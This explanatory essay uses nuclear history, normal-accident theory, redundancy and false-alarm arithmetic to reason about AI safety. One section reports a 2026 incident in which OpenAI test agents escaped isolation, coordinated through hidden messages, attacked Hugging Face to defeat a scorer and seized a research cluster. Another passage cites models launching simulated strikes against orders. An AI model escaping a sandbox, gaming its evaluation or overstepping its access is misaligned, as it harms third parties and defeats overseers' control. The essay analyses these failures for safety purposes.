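# Nuclear Analogies for AI Safety: Accidents, Fail-Safe Control, Second-Strike Deterrence and Cooperation with Adversaries

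## What the nuclear comparison is and what it is meant to show

People who draw the nuclear analogy in AI safety use nuclear history, strategy and engineering to reason about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some care mostly about safety engineering, and study how the people in charge of nuclear weapons kept them from going off by mistake or falling into the wrong hands. Others care about rivalry between states, and look to the Cold War to learn how two hostile powers can hold catastrophic weapons without fighting. Officials and executives also use the comparison. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI version of the US regulator for nuclear power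 plants.

### Deterrents, command systems and AI models

A nuclear deterrent is an arsenal that a state keeps to discourage attack. If it works, it works because any aggressor expects retaliation to do it more harm than the attack could gain. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, write that American deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that US forces can strike under any circumstances. The United States therefore spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts their combined total at about 12,187 at the start of 2026. About 4,012 of those were deployed with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert.

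Command and control means the people, equipment and procedures through which a government decides whether to use nuclear weapons and gets its order to the crews. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making the decision, directing the forces (which includes preventing unauthorised use) and keeping the forces trained and maintained. The American system has more than 250 components, from early-warning satellites to airborne command posts, and it grew piecemeal over decades. It must meet what specialists call the always/never requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president has ordered, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy describe these two outcomes as opposed. For instance, a lock that stops a thief can also delay a crew with a valid order.

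A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or programming. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the results improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model. An AI agent is a model that software has connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. An agent can place an order or run code itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns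 an answer for somebody to read.

### Four dangers that "accident" runs together

Writers on nuclear weapons use the word "accident" loosely. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* lists four scenarios that American policy has grouped under accidental nuclear war: unauthorised use, mechanical failure that sets off a weapon, false warning of an attack, and an incident or crisis that one side misreads. The US National Academies report *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats unauthorised war as a separate category and uses "accidental" only for an unintended mishap that leads to war. Discussions of AI have the same ambiguity, and often include deliberate misuse as well. Anyone who wants to apply measures that prevented nuclear accidents to AI has to know which danger each measure was meant to address.

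A technical accident is a malfunction that causes unintended harm. A nuclear example is a warhead that detonates because a part fails or the aircraft carrying it crashes. Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that no known accident, false alarm or near miss has ended in a detonation, though in a few cases only one person's judgment under pressure prevented it. A comparable AI accident would be a model on a weapons platform that operates in conditions unlike its training data and causes a catastrophe its operators did not intend. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, discuss failures of this kind.

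Unauthorised use is use by someone who can operate the weapon or system but is not entitled to. During the coup of August 1991, eight Soviet officials cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev and the officers responsible for his nuclear communications from the outside world for three days, and civilian control of the arsenal lapsed. According to Wan, loyal officers reportedly disabled the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch. The everyday AI example is jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get round a model's safeguards and obtains, say, instructions for building a weapon.

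*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) defines war by misperception as an attack by a nation that wrongly believes it is counterattacking. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Fujimoto and Benz discuss an AI version of this risk, citing the policy researcher Chris Meserole's remark that if one country's military AI causes an accident and another country reads it as aggression, calming the situation will be very hard. Governments usually settle such incidents by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. A government that cannot explain why its system failed, or promise that it will not fail again, has little to offer in that exchange.

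Deliberate use happens when a government or group understands the situation and decides to do harm, rather than causing it through a malfunction or mistake. The United States did this when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In Klyman and Piliero's AI example, a terrorist uses a system built for drug discovery to make a neurotoxin.

Any of the first three dangers can start an accidental war, one that no government decided on beforehand. These dangers overlap. A launch in response to a false alarm is both intended and mistaken, which is why Wan distrusts the usual split between intentional and inadvertent use. Wan files false alarms under accidental use, while Barrett and colleagues give them a class of their own. The separate class is more useful here, because better-built warheads would not stop a leader from acting on a false report. AI adds a borderline case that nuclear weapons never posed.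 Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations of 12 recent language models in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. For the developer this is a malfunction, but to the supervisor it looks more like an officer's insubordination, because an AI agent can be both the equipment and its operator.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ and can conflict. In Wan's scheme, states reduce the risk of accidents with safety features and better operator control, and the risk of unauthorised use by denying access. To reduce the risks of escalation in a crisis and of use under declared policy, they behave more predictably and narrow the conditions for use. Supporters of taking missiles off alert, for example, say it makes an inadvertent launch less likely, while opponents say it weakens deterrence and makes an enemy first strike more tempting.

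### When a nuclear measure carries over

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha defines an argument from analogy as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. This support can be stronger or weaker, but it falls short of proof. Counting similarities is a poor way to measure it. Klyman and Piliero's chart lists ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has. These equal totals don't show whether the analogy supports a particular safety measure, because each measure depends on perhaps one or two of the twenty features.

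The philosopher Nancy Cartwright offers a sharper rule for judging whether a social policy that succeeded in one place will succeed in another. In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) asks for evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in the new place and that all the supporting factors it needs are present there. Hardie (2012), Cartwright's co-author on a guide to evidence-based policy, gives the example of security cameras. They need enough police nearby to make an arrest likely, but if they work by deterring offenders, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage. One therefore has to understand how a measure works before looking for the conditions it needs.

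The same rule gives a test for everything that AI safety borrows from the nuclear case. It involves establishing what a measure did there and how, identifying the condition that let it work, and checking whether AI meets that condition. If it does, the nuclear record is evidence for the measure. Otherwise, the measure may still be a good idea, but it has to be justified without the nuclear record.

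Arms inspection shows how the test works. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. This worked because the banned missile gave off a physical signature that experts could check against an objective standard. Dangerous capabilities in AI models currently have no such signature. Researchers are trying to read the internal workings of neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts across the field would accept. The success of missile inspection is therefore no reason to expect that inspectors could certify what a model will or won't do.

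One weakness of the test is that it depends on success in the nuclear case, which is hard to show for deterrence. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who observe that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty-one years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that could mean either that the safeguards worked or that everyone was lucky.

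### What researchers have done with the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of this literature and covers 43 works. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" and "nonproliferation". Hatz then screened the results by title, abstract and introduction, and checked reference lists for further works. The survey includes only works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. It excludes works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendation for AI, and works that only proposed applying existing treaties or law to particular AI applications.

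Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and Toby Ord concludes in a 2022 study in this area that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time at the end. The second area is international security. Here, Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find that investment in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. This area also includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

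The third area is international institutions and agreements, where the dominant idea is an "IAEA for AI". Most of the analyses Hatz reviews stress the limits of that model, and verification is the recurring difficulty. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study is more hopeful. Baker argues that verification may be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips, which are physical objects, and governments prepare the methods in time. Inspecting chips is more likely to pass the condition test than inspecting a model's behaviour. The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, borrows mostly from nuclear power stations. Its recommendations include that developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, that they report incidents, and that liability rules cover catastrophic failures. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

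Hatz's central finding is that the comparison is useful even where nobody wants to copy a nuclear institution. Theories of deterrence, stability and arms control give writers precise terms for describing AI rivalry, including how it differs from nuclear rivalry. The comparison also offers warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading, as an attempt to cement American dominance. Some authors conclude that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will meet the same response. Finally, the comparison widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. If governments once seriously considered handing over control of fissionable materials, a comparably drastic proposal for computing power is harder to dismiss as naive.

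Klyman and Piliero object that the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities, because AI is general-purpose, private firms in many countries build it, and a released model is easy to copy. They expect copying nuclear policy to fail against the most dangerous uses of advanced models, and would rather learn from cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. Hatz cites several other critics who agree, some of whom add that AI changes too fast and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can provide a language, a warning or a wider range of options even if the two technologies are not closely similar, and that we can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

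The reply is right about language. It is weaker on warnings, which have to pass the same test as recommendations. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if rivals would see an AI proposal the way Moscow saw that plan. As for widening the range of policy options, a precedent shows that a bold policy was once thinkable, and in this case the policy failed. The selection of works also biases the result, because a review limited to authors who drew on the nuclear case for recommendations will mostly include people who found it useful. Still, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Klyman and Piliero themselves want the United States and China to talk as the superpowers did, and to share AI safety technology as the Americans shared coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. They object to wholesale copying, which many of the works in Hatz's review also reject.

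Some authors use the nuclear comparison while conceding that it fits badly. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, also compares it to the Industrial Revolution and the history of computing, and names the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference. Fujimoto and Benz admit that no historical analogy captures AI and give three reasons for relying on this one: nuclear arms control dealt with risks on a comparable scale, it left the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable trust, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The first and third reasons explain why the comparison gets attention, but only the record of agreements bears on whether a measure would work. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a less encouraging case, the Biological Weapons Convention, which still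 has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the number of private and public parties involved, the spread of research capability around the world, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

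## Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technical accidents can't be traced to the broken part or human error that investigators usually look for. He based his general theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) recounts that nobody could name a single cause of the meltdown, and that several components interacted in a way that bypassed the designers' safety measures. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it arises from the way the system is built, not because such accidents are frequent.

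### Perrow's argument

The theory rests on two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned, so that operators can't see what is happening or can't understand it straight away. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly changes the others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture disturbs little else. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, because anyone can see where it has stopped. Perrow's argument concerns systems with both properties:

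1. Parts of any large system fail from time to time, and so do the people who run it. Most of these failures are trivial.
2. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in more ways than a designer can list, so some combinations have no safeguard against them.
3. When one of these combinations occurs, the operators don't understand it at first and may make it worse.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread before the operators have worked out what to do.
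5. If the system runs for long enough, such a combination will turn up.

The system will therefore eventually have an accident that no designer foresaw. Perrow argued that extra safety devices don't solve the problem, because each one adds parts and hidden interactions. He concluded that society should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

The five steps show only that an accident will happen eventually, not how soon. A plant that fails once in ten thousand years fits them as well as one that fails every decade. Perrow's claim about safety devices is also open to challenge, although he had good examples. Engineers had fitted a piece of zirconium inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept such cases but point out that Perrow considers only one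 way to make a system safer, which is to add backups (redundancy). Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove needless complexity or loosen the coupling. They can even limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at Berkeley began instead with three organisations that ran hazardous technology far more reliably than organisation theory predicted. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear power station. The high-reliability school, as it became known, attributed this reliability to the way people worked there. Leaders agreed that safety mattered as much as performance. Crews trained constantly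 and could act on their own judgment, staff reported mistakes and near misses so that others could learn from them, and there was plenty of backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), summed up the school's assumption: "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations were not complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that staff knew almost everything technical about their work. Safety was also nearly the whole purpose of the work. That changes in combat, and Dulac and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a warship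 whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

The school's advice may therefore be good, but its evidence comes from places where people understood the technology, had slack to recover from errors and rarely had to trade safety against the main task. Those are the conditions to look for before applying the advice elsewhere.

### Sagan's test on American nuclear forces

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against the record of US nuclear weapons. He used formerly classified archives, which held what the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, calls "a hidden history of frightening 'close calls'". This was a hard test for Perrow's theory. If good organisation can prevent accidents anywhere, it should have prevented them in the nuclear forces, which had money, discipline, layers of backup and an apparently excellent safety record.

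High-reliability theory predicts that backups will catch failures, commanders will put safety first and units will learn from their mistakes. Perrow's theory predicts that backups will interact in unplanned ways, safety will compete with other goals and people will have reasons to play down what went wrong. Sagan found that the archival record fitted Perrow's predictions better. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for example, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on missiles at its test base in California, and then launched an unarmed missile from the same base because the test was already scheduled. Nobody had considered how the launch might look to the Soviet Union. Safety could also never be the only goal under the always/never requirement. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the commands "have been asked to do the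 impossible".

Sagan's example of a safeguard that created a danger is the bomber crash near Thule, in Greenland. The United States had a radar station at Thule Air Base to warn of Soviet missiles. If commanders in North America lost contact with the station, they would not know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or equipment had failed. According to *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash*, from 1961 the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear bombs over the base so that its crew could look down and report.

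On 21 January 1968, fire broke out on one of these aircraft, which was carrying four nuclear bombs. The crew bailed out, and six of the seven survived. According to *Thule Crash Cleanup Operations* (1968), a US government record, the abandoned plane made a U-turn "for unknown reasons" and hit the ice about 7.5 miles from the base. The crash contaminated the area with plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. Commanders had wanted the aircraft to be an independent check on the radar, but it could also have destroyed the radar. If the plane had hit the radar station, they would have lost the link to the station and the crew who were there to explain the loss at the same moment. If a bomb had also gone off, the evidence would have looked very much like a Soviet attack. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with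 Nuclear Weapons*.

La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had described how a few unusual organisations work, and had never promised that good management prevents every accident. Near misses are as ambiguous as the long absence of nuclear war, because Sagan credits common sense and luck with keeping them from becoming accidents, while a high-reliability theorist can credit the defences. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and one of Dulac's co-authors, credits simple mechanical devices and rigorous procedures with preventing accidental detonations, and counts Thule among the few incidents in a long and successful record.

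Leveson's point is compatible with Perrow's diagnosis. The bomb, a simple device, stayed safe when it crashed, while the complex warning network around it could have misled everyone. But the bomb's record does undermine Perrow's pessimism about safety engineering, because its designers made it safer by keeping it simple.

### Why backups protect less than they appear to

Simple arithmetic explains the dispute over redundancy. Suppose three barriers stand between a fault and a disaster, and each fails once in every 100 demands. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

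Now suppose 5% of each barrier's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a power cut or a shared design error. The probability of this common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Independent failures of all three barriers add less than one in a million to that. The system is about 500 times more likely to fail than in the first calculation.

Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind would lower the estimate that assumes independent failures to one in 100 million, but the real risk would stay at about one in 2,000. Cutting the shared portion of failures from 5% to 1% would help much more, lowering the real risk to roughly one in 10,000. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* therefore tells analysts to assess the dependencies among failures as well as the uncertainty of each one.

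Sagan later argued that backups can make a system less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An extra guard may introduce a fault that defeats all the other guards, for example if the new guard is a thief. Guards may also slacken because they expect a colleague to act, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of these three hypotheses. By contrast, Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, contends that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. The arithmetic is consistent with both views. Even with the common cause, three barriers are twenty times safer than one, but nobody should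 count on the further 500-fold improvement without evidence that the barriers are independent.

### Normal accidents in AI

Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so operators often can't tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attack. They may also fail to recognise near misses, and so lose the warnings that other industries learn from. Many AI systems act too fast for a supervisor to stop them. A supervisor who has time to act may still approve whatever the machine proposes, as happened when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Automatic monitors and tripwires add more parts that can fail unnoticed.

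Maas allows for exceptions. A biased algorithm that advises courts can do serious harm, but people carry out its recommendations slowly enough to check them. In healthcare or transport, everyone involved has an interest in safe operation and a reason to share lessons. These conditions are mostly absent on a battlefield or in a race between developers, where speed is an advantage and rivals don't tell each other about their failures.

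These exceptions show that coupling depends mostly on how people use a model. The same model is loosely coupled to the world as a chatbot and tightly coupled as an agent with access to a company's network. Most of Maas's remedies follow from this: reducing the coupling or the opacity, limiting a system's speed and autonomy outside the setting it was built for, and using different kinds of AI to prevent common-cause failures, in which one flaw makes every system fail.

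The high-reliability school's conditions are harder to meet. No AI developer has the nearly complete technical knowledge that the Berkeley researchers found on aircraft carriers, and for a company that sells models, safety is one goal among several. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) nonetheless draws on both schools and adds principles from AI safety to cover the risks of more intelligent components.

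### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be cut off from each other and from the internet. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

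No human directed any of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know it was happening. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, the day agents also gained control of one of the company's own research clusters. The damage the companies disclosed was limited, according to Scientific American.

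OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows which safeguards failed together. The barriers separating agents from each other and from the internet depended on the same internal service, and weaknesses in that service let the agents past both. Most of OpenAI's other defences were missing because it treated an internal test as lower-risk than a public release. It had not applied the protections that surround its public products, and it was not running the monitors that read models' written reasoning. The company later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitors would have alerted security staff over a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

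*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, applies Perrow's label to the incident. The label is about half right. Nobody had planned for a service that supplies software to become a message board, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But the coupling was fairly loose, because the attack took days and a working monitor would have left time to stop it. The danger was also not entirely unforeseen, since an OpenAI team had seen an agent posting messages and getting onto the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what those messages meant. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. A high-reliability theorist would call that a failure of reporting, which an organisation can fix.

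The commentary also says we should welcome such accidents because we can learn from them, as when a runaway program disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first computer emergency response team. It faults Perrow for not considering that a society might prefer occasional accidents to rebuilding its technology. Learning from accidents is a reasonable policy as long as the accidents do little harm, but Perrow wanted to rule out only the systems whose accidents would be extremely serious.

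The evidence has limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered little more than one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Commenters on the forum LessWrong complained that the *Brief independent investigation* was far too narrow in scope and that OpenAI had too much control for it to count as independent. METR stands by its findings, and the two reports agree on the main events, though both rely on records that OpenAI supplied.

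### Parts that pursue goals

Normal accident theory deals mainly with parts that fail, not with parts that search for ways around a barrier. It includes human operators, but they generally want the plant to work and err by misreading what it is doing. A valve sticks at a roughly constant rate, so it makes sense to say that a barrier fails once in 100 demands. An agent that can't complete its task tries something else, so it tests the same barrier repeatedly. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

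Having many agents makes this worse. If, for illustration, each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap and 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If that agent can then tell the others, they can all use the gap, even though each was unlikely to find it alone.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) credits Sagan with showing that guards are not like redundant technical components, because they affect each other's performance. The AI agents OpenAI describes also affected each other. One held back because the action it was considering looked unauthorised, then proceeded when another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents refused to take part at all, but an attack that needs only some of the agents can continue without them.

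The attack has a parallel with Thule, because the agents' expectation of a safeguard against cheating helped to drive it. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the answers they needed. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they looked for ways to defeat that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no such check.

Perrow's theory therefore explains where the gaps come from, but not how quickly something will find them. To account for that, designers have to assume that the system will search for its weakest barrier, as a security engineer assumes a burglar will. A program that keeps trying until it gets a passing score will probe its barriers whether or not it has anything like a human motive. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, and Dooms, in *VUB professor Ann Dooms in De Tijd*, rightly criticise accounts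 that describe the agents as a civilisation whose members sacrifice themselves. Haldar also calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, alignment being the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. Better isolation addresses the systems problem, but it would not teach an agent to stop when its task is impossible, which OpenAI is now trying to do through training.

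### Weapons or reactors

Contributors to online forums on AI safety have disagreed about which part of nuclear history the risks of AI resemble. One found it odd to compare cooperation on AI with cooperation on nuclear weapons, because states build weapons to do harm on purpose, while the discussion concerned accidents, which nobody wants. A reactor accident such as Chernobyl seemed a closer comparison to that contributor. Others replied that weapons programmes also carry accident risks. Before the first atomic test, the mathematician Richard Hamming checked a calculation of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and could vouch for the arithmetic but not the physics.

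The deeper disagreement was about incentives. Defenders of the weapons comparison said states had raced to build the bomb despite its dangers, and AI developers would do the same. Critics answered that a bomb does not harm the side that uses it first, while an AI system that escapes control would harm its developer too, and that this should weaken the motive to race. That answer works only if developers agree about the danger. A developer who thinks the risk is small, or would rather take it than lose to a rival, will still race.

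The choice between reactors and weapons as the analogy matters little for understanding how accidents happen, since Perrow based the theory on a reactor and Sagan applied it to weapons. It matters more for predicting how much care people will take. The reactor comparison suits cases in which everyone wants safe operation, and AI development may not be one of them because of the competition Maas describes. Reactor accidents are also the usual example of accidents that force governments to act. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) says some experts had been expecting a "Three Mile Island for AI" and asks whether the July attack was it.

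Another forum contributor objected to the word "accident" in any such comparison, arguing that it excuses developers who should have known better. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May partly support this objection. But under Perrow's theory, responsibility lies with the people who decided to build the system and keep it running, rather than with the operator on duty.

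## Accidental war and false alarms

Perrow's theory predicts that a warning network will sometimes report an attack that isn't happening. Whether war follows depends on what people do in the next few minutes and how much they can find out before they have to decide.

### From warning to launch

In the United States, a missile warning becomes a launch order in roughly five steps:

1. Satellites register the heat of a missile's engines within a minute or so of launch. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it rises above the horizon.
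2. Officers at a warning centre check their equipment, compare the sources and tell senior commanders how confident they are that the attack is real.
3. If they can't rule it out, commanders call an emergency conference with the president and set out the options.
4. The president chooses one and uses a code to prove who is speaking.
5. The order passes down a chain of officers to the launch crews, who check that it is genuine and fire.

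A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. Steps other than the president's decision take up much of this time, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. The deadline exists mostly because some missiles sit in fixed silos, whose locations an enemy knows. A government that fears losing these missiles may plan to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has gone off. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch, and Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that launching on warning could start a nuclear war by mistake if the report is false.

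Short warning time is dangerous mainly because it rules out the best test of an alarm, which is to wait half an hour and see whether any missiles land. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have only minutes to decide in some scenarios but days or weeks in others. The pressure also depends on which weapons a country has. Lin observes that a state without silo missiles would have less to fear from a false report, because it would have no vulnerable missiles to launch in a hurry.

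### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training tape into the live warning computer. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president on board. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the alert ended within minutes.

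On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the erratic figures, and once more the sensors themselves showed no attack. The cause was a failing chip, worth less than a dollar, in a communications device. The device constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

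On 26 September 1983, Petrov judged a Soviet alert of five incoming American missiles to be false. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the computer gave the alert its highest confidence level, and Petrov was under instructions to report it up the chain at once. Instead he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he doubted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The Center says Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had passed the alert on. That is probably too strong, since his superiors would also have had radars that showed nothing.

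On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a bigger attack. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The alarm ended within minutes, when the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

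### Safety or luck

It can be argued that the checks worked. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked a second source of information before anyone asked the president to choose. In 1995, data from the same radar that raised the alarm also ended it. The 1983 alarm is the strongest evidence of luck, because a more obedient officer than Petrov could have been on duty that night. The timing was also lucky. Relations were very bad in 1983, but none of the four alarms came during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders would have found an attack much easier to believe. The 1980 alarm came only seven months after the 1979 alarm, through a different fault in the same warning network.

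Four false alarms that ended without war are too few to show whether the system was safe or just lucky. Even if each alarm had been so dangerous that it had a one in ten chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all four would still have been 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

*AI In The Line Of Fire* cites the false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 as evidence that human judgment is irreplaceable. Petrov's response in 1983 supports this well, but the 1979 alarm gives weaker support, because a human error probably put the tape in the computer. The officers' judgment in 1979 would also have been worth little with only the screens to go on. They had separate evidence and a few minutes to examine it. An AI system in the same position would have to preserve both that evidence and the time to examine it.

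### Why most alarms are false

Separate evidence matters so much because, when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the sensor is good. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a sensor catches 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine, though many people would guess that almost all of them were.

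When attacks are very rare, even a sensor with a small error rate gives far more false alarms than true ones. If an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and the sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 0.1% of other days, then over 10 million days it will detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore means about a 1% chance of attack.

A second sensor that is just as good and fails independently would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but agree with only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 98 out of 108, or about 90%. Retaliating on that evidence would still carry a nearly one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

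| What the sensors report | Days with an attack | Days without one | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alarms, second not consulted | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Both alarm, independent errors | 98 | about 10 | about 90% |
| Both alarm, 5% of false alarms shared | 98 | about 510 | about 16% |
| First alarms, second is silent | about 1 | about 9,990 | about 0.01% |

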